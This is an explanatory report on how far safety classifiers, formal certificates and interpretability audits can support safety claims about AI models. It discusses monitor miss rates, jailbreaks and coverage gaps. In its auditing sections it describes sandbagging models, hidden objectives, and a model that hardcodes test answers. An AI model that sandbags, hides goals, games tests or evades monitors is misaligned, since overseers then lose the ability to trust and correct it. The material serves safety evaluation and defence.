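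As in the Opus 4.8 bounty, many attempts were presumably related, so this result doesn't mean the miss rate is 1 in 198,000. It is also weak evidence of progress. Red-teamers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design. At that rate, we would expect 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and even if every query were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

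Whether attacks were found on an intermediate version of the system depended heavily on who was searching. Participants in its bounty programme made 569,000 queries without finding a single attack that got the system to answer every target question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Automated search has since become more powerful. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. A developer can use such a system before release to find and fix inputs the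 classifiers miss, but an attacker with a similar tool could find the remaining ones faster than the human results suggest.

Some attacks that a classifier misses do less damage than others, because a disguise that gets past the classifier can also make the model worse at its task. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two such attacks, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. However, the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

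Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A developer therefore shouldn't claim that determined attackers will rarely succeed just because the average miss rate is low.

### When the traffic changes

A monitor's error rates can also get worse without anyone attacking it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs performed poorly on inputs much longer than those in training. This can happen when a probe averages its score over the whole input, because 200 harmful tokens in a 100,000-token file then carry only 0.2% of the weight.

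Their new designs handled long inputs, but coping with other changes, such as conversations with many turns, also required more varied training data. They got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The chemistry company should therefore test its filter on long uploads before allowing them, even if the filter does well on short messages.

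A company could try to detect such changes from the monitor's own scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80% gives no error signal unless somebody labels the new cases. Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. For every possible score, the alarm calculates the share of scores at or below that value in each group, and goes off if the largest difference between the shares is too big. In 800 simulated trials with four classifiers, it correctly detected 86.8% of the changes. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average.

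These changes were large because the new inputs were mostly harmful and the earlier ones were benign. But only 1 in 10,000 of the chemistry company's messages is an attempt to get the recipe, so a window of 100 messages would contain one about 1% of the time. If every attacker switched to a disguise that the filter missed, their messages would get low scores, like everyone else's, and the distribution of scores would hardly change. The alarm is therefore close to useless for detecting that a few attackers have found a way through, though it is useful for noticing that customers have started to send a new kind of message.

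Ordinary variety in traffic can also set off the alarm. Leong found 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic when the alarm had not been recalibrated on similar traffic. Leong also tried adapting the classifiers automatically after an alarm by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the procedure gave every example the same minimum weight, so it made no real adjustment, and it did so without reporting an error. Simplifying the data first helped on the one type of change that Leong retested. A company that recalibrates its filter should therefore label some of the new traffic to check that the filter has improved.

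Some monitors fail without making any judgement. Leong asked three reasoning models, which write out hidden reasoning before they answer, to score prompts for safety within a limit of 16 tokens. None returned a valid score in 100 tries, because hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the surrounding software treats an empty reply as "safe", every answer gets through. Leong recommends counting an empty reply as a failure of the monitor.

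### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

All these error rates describe inputs that pass through the monitor. If c is the share of the model's failures that the monitor checks, and m is its miss rate on those, the share of failures that reach someone is

c × m + (1 − c).

A filter that checks 99% of leaks and misses 0.1% of those it checks lets through about 1.1% of all leaks, 11 times its miss rate. Improving the filter's accuracy can't bring that below 1%, because it never checks the other 1% of leaks.

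In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind. The company pays outside contractors to provide training feedback by talking to its models and rating their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They had been vetted by outside vendors, and Anthropic says a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

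This happened because a flag meant only for internal use switched off the blocking. The flag also switched off the logging, so the traffic never reached any later review. Eleven months without an alarm from these platforms was therefore no evidence that the contractors' conversations were harmless.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

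This is decent evidence that there was no widespread, obvious misuse. But the search was itself a monitor with a miss rate, and reading the flagged transcripts can't reveal what it missed. It also flagged very little. At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's production system, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags. The comparison is rough, since a transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors don't write like customers, but it suggests the search caught only fairly blatant cases. If Anthropic reported what share of the known harmful red-teaming transcripts the search had flagged, readers could estimate how many other harmful transcripts it would have missed.

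The gap also undermined an earlier safety claim. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed the classifiers, tested through bounties and other red-teaming, among the company's protections. The report used evidence about monitored traffic to support a conclusion about all the company's activities, which required assuming that dangerous traffic would pass through the monitor. Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the risk at that time to "low".

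The classifier gap on these platforms lasted until April 2026. That month, Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained that incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The company thinks the larger gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, shares that worry and adds that if somebody claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

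Other gaps are deliberate. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its classifiers and gives some outside testers models with reduced safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, before the summer's incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. Such gaps can be sensible, but a claim about the monitor doesn't cover them, so a safety case needs a separate argument for each.

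A company can check coverage without knowing anything about jailbreaks. It can compare the number of answers the model's servers produced with the number the monitor scored, and investigate any difference. It can also regularly test every route to the model, including contractors' tools and staff accounts, by sending a harmless message that the filter should always block and checking that the filter blocked it and recorded the block.

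### Which decisions a monitor supports

Monitors are best suited to deciding whether to send or withhold one answer. Passing the filter is evidence that an answer is safe. In the example with 1 leak in 10,000, it lowers the chance that the answer contains the recipe to about 5 in a million, provided the answer resembles the test cases.

When a developer releases a model behind an interface, a monitor can be a large part of the safety argument. The developer then needs separate miss rates for attackers and ordinary users, evidence that all the relevant traffic passes through the monitor, and a plan for retesting the monitor when the traffic changes.

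A monitor does not help show that a model's weights are safe to publish, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the monitor. This is true even of a probe, which reads the model's internal activity but is separate from the model. A user who kept the probe would have to test it again after fine-tuning, because training can change the activity it reads.

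## Formal verification: guarantees near one input and over all inputs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, whereas red-teaming, test sets and measured miss rates all rely on inputs that somebody has. If the chemistry company proved that its filter blocks every message in some set, even an attacker who searched the whole set would find no message that gets through. This would be very useful if the set included the messages attackers actually send. Anyone relying on a proof should therefore check which inputs it covers and what it guarantees about them.

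### A guarantee around one input

Most certificates for neural networks are local, meaning they cover all inputs within some distance of one stated input. Randomized smoothing is a popular way to produce them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its name and its standard guarantee.

Let f be an ordinary classifier, such as a network that labels photographs. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs f on the noisy copies. Its answer, g(x), is the label that f gives most often.

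Suppose f labels noisy copies of the image x "cat" with probability at least p, where p is above one half. An attacker alters the image by a distance d, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. This moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and f may label fewer of them "cat". Since the shape of the region that f labels "cat" is unknown, the proof assumes the worst possible shape, which Cohen and colleagues show has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change.

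Along any one direction, the noise follows a bell curve. The boundary must therefore be at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The attack brings the boundary closer by d, so the probability of "cat" is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is above one half, and "cat" still wins, as long as d is smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

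With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is 1.16. No change to this image smaller than 1.16 can alter the label g gives it.

A radius of 1.16 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size is enough to turn a single value from black to white. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change moves each value by less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps. A second photograph of the same cat would almost certainly be outside the radius.

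The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee. The guarantee also depends on an estimate of p, because nobody can run f on every possible noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to find a lower limit for p, which left at most a 0.1% chance that any one certificate was false. Among a million such certificates, up to about a thousand could be false.

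### Certified accuracy is an average

Researchers usually summarise these certificates as certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that g labels correctly and for which R is at least r. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

The figure "49% certified accuracy" combines a worst-case claim with a per-distribution claim. Each certificate is a worst-case claim because it covers every small change to one image. The 49% is the share of 500 test images that g labelled correctly with a large enough radius, so it is a per-distribution claim with the usual sampling error. The share could be quite different on photographs from another source. The other 51% includes images that g labelled wrongly and images that it labelled correctly but without a large enough radius.

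An advantage of certificates over an ordinary test score is that a system can compute one for each new input during use. On Cohen and colleagues' hardware, this took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. However, the correct label of a new image is unknown, so the certificate can show only that the system's own label is stable. If f confidently misclassifies a cat as a dog, g gets a large radius for "dog". Likewise, if the chemistry company's filter passed a disguised request for the recipe, a certificate for that decision would guarantee that slight variations of the request also pass.

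### Neighbourhoods of a prompt

Text causes a further problem because language models read discrete tokens, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is not well defined for them. A certificate could count changed characters instead, but that count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "Now" and "not" differ by one letter but mean different things, while two requests for the same recipe may share no words.

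SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives a certificate for it against attacks that add a specially designed suffix to the end of a harmful request. The certificate assumes that the attack works with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. This assumption is used to calculate the chance that a single copy resists the attack, and then the chance that most copies do. If each copy independently resists with probability 0.8, a majority of 11 copies resists with probability 98.8%.

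The assumption about ε is a linking assumption, and attackers can look for attacks that violate it. For example, a jailbreak written as an ordinary story would probably still work with a few typing errors. If it failed on each copy only 20% of the time, it would fail against the majority vote 1.2% of the time.

Random changes to a prompt are easier to handle than deliberate ones. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies formatting changes, typing errors and similar variations that preserve meaning, using three open-weight models on tasks where the first token decides the answer. A per-example certificate guarantees that at most a tenth of the randomly altered versions of one known prompt will fail. A population certificate guarantees a level of performance on altered versions of new, individually unchecked prompts from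 the same distribution. The table gives averages across tasks after the researchers corrected a systematic shift that such changes cause in the models' outputs.

| Model | Formatting: examples certified | Formatting: population guarantee | Typing errors etc.: examples certified | Typing errors etc.: population guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.4% | 8.4% | 29.5% | 15.8% |
| Olmo | 36.4% | 22.9% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
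| Qwen | 55.7% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 42.8% |

The population guarantee is lower than the per-example guarantee in every case. The per-example figure applies only to individual examples, so it can't be quoted as a guarantee for next month's prompts. Both guarantees are also conservative, since the models answered altered versions of certified examples almost perfectly. But neither certificate covers an attacker, who wouldn't pick an altered version at random.

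Other researchers try to bound the probability of harm directly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a lower bound on q(x), the probability of a harmful output for one fixed prompt. This can prove that an input is dangerous, since a lower bound of 0.001 disproves a claim that q(x) is below 0.0001. An upper bound would be needed to show that the input is safe. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes upper bounds on risk that hold with high probability under stated assumptions for a particular model configuration, so a changed configuration would need a new bound. It also uses a guardrail model to steer token selection so that the system stays within its bound.

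A developer can also seek certificates for a monitor. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies formal methods to guardrail classifiers, analysing their internal representations of harmful prompts instead of the text. It finds regions of failure even in classifiers that had done well in tests. It also builds a statistical model of where harmful prompts lie among these representations. It could certify correct classification for 90% of the modelled distribution for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT.

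These percentages are not catch rates, because a classifier may well catch harmful prompts that the method can't certify, and real attacks may not follow the statistical model. Some points in a failure region may not correspond to any text a user could type.

### Properties that hold for every input

A global property holds for every input a model can receive. Proving one would rule out any violation, even one caused by a trigger phrase that no feasible test could find.

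Global properties are harder to state than local ones. We can state that a classifier's label stays the same near one image without defining the correct label. Across all images the correct label varies, so a global property must specify the right output for each image, which would require a mathematical definition of a cat, for example. For the chemistry assistant, it would require a definition that covers the recipe in every wording, language and code.

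Guarantees over all inputs are harder to prove than guarantees near one input. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, even for guarantees near one input. More scalable methods use conservative approximations, and their bounds are often too loose to be useful over a large set of inputs.

A bound can still hold over all inputs if the property is narrow enough. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that an adversarial prompt gets a system with a restricted job, such as customer support, to answer outside its intended domain.

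A simplified scheme shows how a bound can hold for every prompt. The chemistry company trains a small reference model on household chemistry only and never shows it the user's message. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the assistant gives the answer y to input x, and let G(y) be the probability that the reference model produces the same text. The system releases y only if P(y|x) ≤ K·G(y), for some constant K. Then the chance that the system outputs y is at most K·G(y), whatever x is. Adding this up over the set H of all texts that contain the recipe gives, for the system,

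q(x) ≤ K·G(H) for every x.

The user's message doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak can raise the bound, even one that pastes in the recipe and asks the assistant to repeat it. But the company needs a judge to decide which texts belong to H, and G(H) has to be extremely small. If K is a million and at most 1 attempt in 1.2 million may succeed, the reference model must produce the recipe at most once in 1.2 trillion answers, which is far too rare to confirm by ordinary sampling. A smaller K would relax this requirement, but the system would withhold more answers that are unusual and useful.

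### Proving an average over a whole input space

A proof that covers all inputs can also be about a model's average performance over them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 very small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so it is feasible to prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them.

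A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. The researchers found that their models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. They used the network's structure to prove that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the more complicated sequences built from the same numbers. This meant they had to check only the simple ones. Other proofs were even shorter because they replaced parts of the network with approximations.

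| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, but its guarantee is weaker. The proof has to treat whatever the researchers couldn't explain as noise that combines in the most damaging way possible. Small errors then compound, and some of the shortest proofs guarantee only a minimum accuracy of almost zero for models that are nearly perfect.

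These proofs cover every input, but their result is a per-distribution claim, with D weighting all inputs equally. A guarantee of 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs to fail and doesn't identify them. To show that no input fails, the proof would have to bound the failure rate below 1 in 16.8 million. There are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so an average would have to be impossibly precise to rule out a single bad one.

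By mid-2026 this approach had not produced a useful guarantee for a whole language model. Researchers previously had to write each compact proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how they could, in principle, generate one from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network with a single set of features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the errors were too large to give a meaningful bound for the whole model, but the method did give meaningful bounds within individual layers of one type.

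Even much smaller networks can be difficult to analyse. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models that perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a sequence. In January 2026, the largest model that the centre's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they had failed to estimate the accuracy of a 432-parameter model from its weights as efficiently as by sampling. That goal is less demanding than a proof.

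The centre has since studied a different problem, predicting a network's average output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activity changes from one layer to the next, without running a single input. On networks with four hidden layers, this method outperformed sampling with the same computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But these networks had random, untrained weights, and the estimates are accurate only on average, with no guarantee for any particular network. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the work on trained networks still to be done.

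Some researchers choose smaller targets. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a small circuit inside a model makes the same decisions as a simple reference program over a stated set of inputs. It explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes observations about a model's attention on one input and certifies them for a neighbourhood around that input. Both approaches can make a claim about a mechanism more reliable, but connecting that mechanism to harm requires a further argument.

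### Certificates against poisoned training data

A certificate can cover a set of possible changes to the training data instead of a set of inputs. The certificates in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cover every way an attacker could change up to k training examples.

The method divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on the next token. The proof assumes that changing one example gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on the shard containing it. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote to begin a refusal, 21 vote for the first token of the recipe, and 9 vote for something else. An attacker who changes 24 examples can switch at most 24 votes, so the refusal still wins by at least 46 to 45. In general, the winning token is safe from k changes if its lead is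 at least 2k + 1.

Ghitu and Wicker call an output stable if no such attack can change it, and valid if no such attack can turn it into a particular harmful output. Validity is closer to what the chemistry company needs, because it doesn't matter whether a refusal begins with "Sorry" or "I can't". In one experiment, they certified the validity of an agent's tool calls against changes to as much as 0.5% of the training data.

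Each of these certificates covers a huge number of possible training sets but only one prompt. A stable output can also be unsafe. If most of the models leaked the recipe before any attack, the certificate would show that the leak is stable. The method also takes a lot of compute, since many models have to process every prompt.

### Proofs about the software around the model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proves properties of the software that handles the model's output, but does not verify the model itself. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step.

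For agents, the model only proposes an action, such as deleting a file. The software carries it out if a proof shows that the action meets conditions stated in advance. Koomullil tested this on a controlled file system with injected unsafe actions. The checker blocked 67% of them, below the 95% target set before the test but above the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions.

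The one-third of unsafe actions that got through met the stated conditions, so the proofs were correct but the conditions were incomplete. Koomullil distinguishes computational verification, which proves that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would prove that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct in reality. The framework attempts only computational verification, and it relies on five kinds of assumption about people or machine-learning models that it cannot prove, such as whether two sentences are paraphrases. Readers can at least see which assumptions a certificate depends on and reject them.

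### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees about a system's effects on the world. It combines a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

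They argue that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict because they may soon be at least as safety-critical. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety. Ordinary testing often can't provide that evidence for rare and catastrophic failures, as earlier sections showed with searches that found no failures and tests that the system passed.

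One objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification for a system that accepts any text. For example, whether an answer about which cleaning products not to mix does harm depends on what the reader does next, and a world model would have to predict that. For a similar reason, Koomullil does not attempt semantic verification, which would require formalizing the world. A mistake in the world model is also easy to miss because the proof remains valid. AI systems that are good at writing proofs may greatly reduce the work of verification, but someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

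A defender can reply that a specification needn't cover every harm. Someone verifying a power grid controller can specify safe voltages and currents without defining human welfare, and a cautious world model can classify anything uncertain as dangerous. If a developer can't specify safe behaviour for some task, the burden of proof is a reason to keep the system away from that task.

This reply is good for systems with narrow jobs but much less convincing for a general assistant, because limiting the assistant to tasks with a precise specification would exclude most of what people use it for. Dalrymple and colleagues think systems with guarantees could plausibly stay competitive with those without, but nobody has yet demonstrated this for general assistants.

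### Decisions a certificate can carry today

Certificates are currently most useful for limiting what an agent can do. The chemistry company could prove that its ordering software always rejects restricted substances and orders above $500. The agent could still order two permitted substances that make the gas when combined, unless the rules also prohibited that combination.

A certificate can support part of the safety argument for a monitored release. Proving that small alterations can't change an image filter's decision would eliminate one easy kind of attack, so the red team could spend its time on others. A developer that trains on data from strangers might also use poisoning certificates for its most sensitive tool calls, if running the required ensemble of models is practical. Neither kind of certificate gives a failure rate for attackers who rewrite their requests from scratch.

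No certificate described here would justify publishing the weights of a capable language model. Smoothing, voting, reference models and action checks are all parts of the system around the model, so anyone with the weights could run the model without them. Even a proof about the weights would no longer apply once someone fine-tuned them.

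## Interpretability audits: from internal evidence to a claim about the model

A proof needs a mathematically defined property, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a hidden goal. Suppose the chemistry company hired a contractor to fine-tune its assistant for the purchasing department, and now worries that the contractor also trained the model to favour one supplier. The company wants to know that the model has no such objective before letting it place orders on its own. This is a per-model claim, because it has to hold for whatever orders come in.

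Testing the model's answers may not settle the question. The model might favour the supplier only on large orders, or behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that safety training can stop a model from expressing a misaligned goal without removing the goal from its internal activity. An interpretability audit examines that activity for signs of the goal.

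### From activations to a claim about the model

As a model processes an input, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Auditors use several tools to interpret them. The logit lens shows which words the model would produce if a middle layer were its last. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

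*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool made of two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. If the second model can rebuild the activation well, the text must carry much of its information, but some sentences in the text may still be false.

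These tools show only the model's activity on the chosen inputs. To conclude from 50 prompts that the model has no hidden objective, auditors therefore need a linking assumption that such an objective would be present in the activations on those prompts and that their tools would make it readable.

An audit can miss the assistant's supplier preference. If the assistant compares suppliers only when it has to choose one, the preference probably won't appear in its activations while it explains the periodic table. Even if the preference is active on every order, a sparse autoencoder might split it among features that look like ordinary concern for price and delivery time. Proofs based directly on the weights would cover all inputs, but they still work only for very small networks.

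Auditors who do find something also need an extra premise. If a feature for poisonous gases is active while the assistant reads a question about them, the auditors have learned only that the model represents the topic. To claim that the feature reflects an objective, they have to show that it affects what the model does, for example by strengthening it and checking whether the answers change.

### How an auditing game works

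Nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden objectives, so researchers can't directly measure how often audits find them. They use model organisms instead, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. These serve the same purpose as the positive controls that Kaur proposed for red teams. An auditing game usually has four steps:

1. One team trains a flaw into a model and checks that the model really shows it.
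2. The auditors receive the model without being told what the flaw is or, in some games, whether there is one.
3. They investigate with an agreed set of tools and a limited amount of time.
4. They submit their conclusions, and a referee or a grading program compares these with the truth.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model trained to have a hidden objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This showed that an audit can work but gives only a rough idea of how often. If the teams were a random sample of auditors, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on a different flaw.

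### An automated game with 56 models

Human teams are slow to organise, and they can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

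The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus automated continuation of raw text | 58.0% |
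| Chat, plus automated sampling of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus automated prompts with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus activations altered to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Each has a second model write many varied prompts, then collects the audited model's responses. Altering activations to encourage honesty did harm because the altered models often falsely reported misalignment, which led the agent to follow false leads.

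The five tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against disclosure. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

One behaviour shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the activation tools helped the agent find this. Most of them used activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably did little to make the model represent an Anthropic researcher. When the agent had the model write users' messages instead, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15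 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might well have done better.

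These success rates don't show how the agent would treat a model with no planted behaviour. All 56 models had one, and the agent always had to make ten guesses, so it could never conclude that a model was clean. A real audit also has no answer key to show which of the ten guesses, if any, is right.

### What the UK auditors missed

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two partner organisations, in which a red team prepared models for a blue team to audit. Some of the models were innocent, and others sandbagged, meaning they hid their true abilities during tests. The red team trained the sandbagging models to perform badly unless the input contained a password, which let it prove that the abilities were still there.

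The teams used ten models, five in a trial game and five in a harder final one. In the final game, the blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that detect deception in activations. It then had 80 more hours, when it could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | Before training was allowed | After |
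|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks by imitating a weaker model | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking tasks | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switches languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Innocent; a small model padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

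The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest weak model because the red team had trained it to imitate one. The deception probes had correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

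Training was the most useful technique. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability on that kind of test. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The blue team also ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, where later analysis suggests it would have exposed the sandbagging.

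Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The game may also have been easier for the auditors in one respect than a real case, because its rules barred the red team from training models against tools that read activations. Earlier work has shown that such training is possible, and a malicious contractor would be free to do it.

### A detection rate is an average over altered models

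Let a(M) be the chance that an audit finds the flaw in model M. An auditing game's detection rate is the average of a(M) over its model organisms. It has the same form as an average failure rate R(D), but the distribution is over models instead of inputs. To apply the rate to its own assistant, the chemistry company has to assume that a hidden preference in that model would be about as easy to find as the planted flaws.

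Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the rate depends on the way researchers make the organisms. They gave small open models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator with an activation oracle then tried to identify each quirk:

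- In models trained directly to have a quirk, it succeeded 41.1% of the time on average.
- In models trained to imitate the answers of those models, it succeeded 16.3% of the time.
- If the imitated model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers, the figure was 5.6%.

An auditor who had practised only on the first group would overestimate the detection rate for the third more than sevenfold, even though the models behaved similarly. The researchers also built a quirk into the data for one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise in practice. These models were often harder to interpret than those that learned the quirk in a separate step afterwards.

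Model organisms can also be harder to interpret than normal models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the same organisms and found that training had damaged some of them. One repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens revealed more about the quirks of organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A detection rate measured on damaged organisms could therefore be too low for an undamaged model, so the company can't be sure whether its estimate is too high or too low.

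### Behaviour that nobody planted

Flaws that arise in ordinary training may differ from planted ones in a more basic way. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

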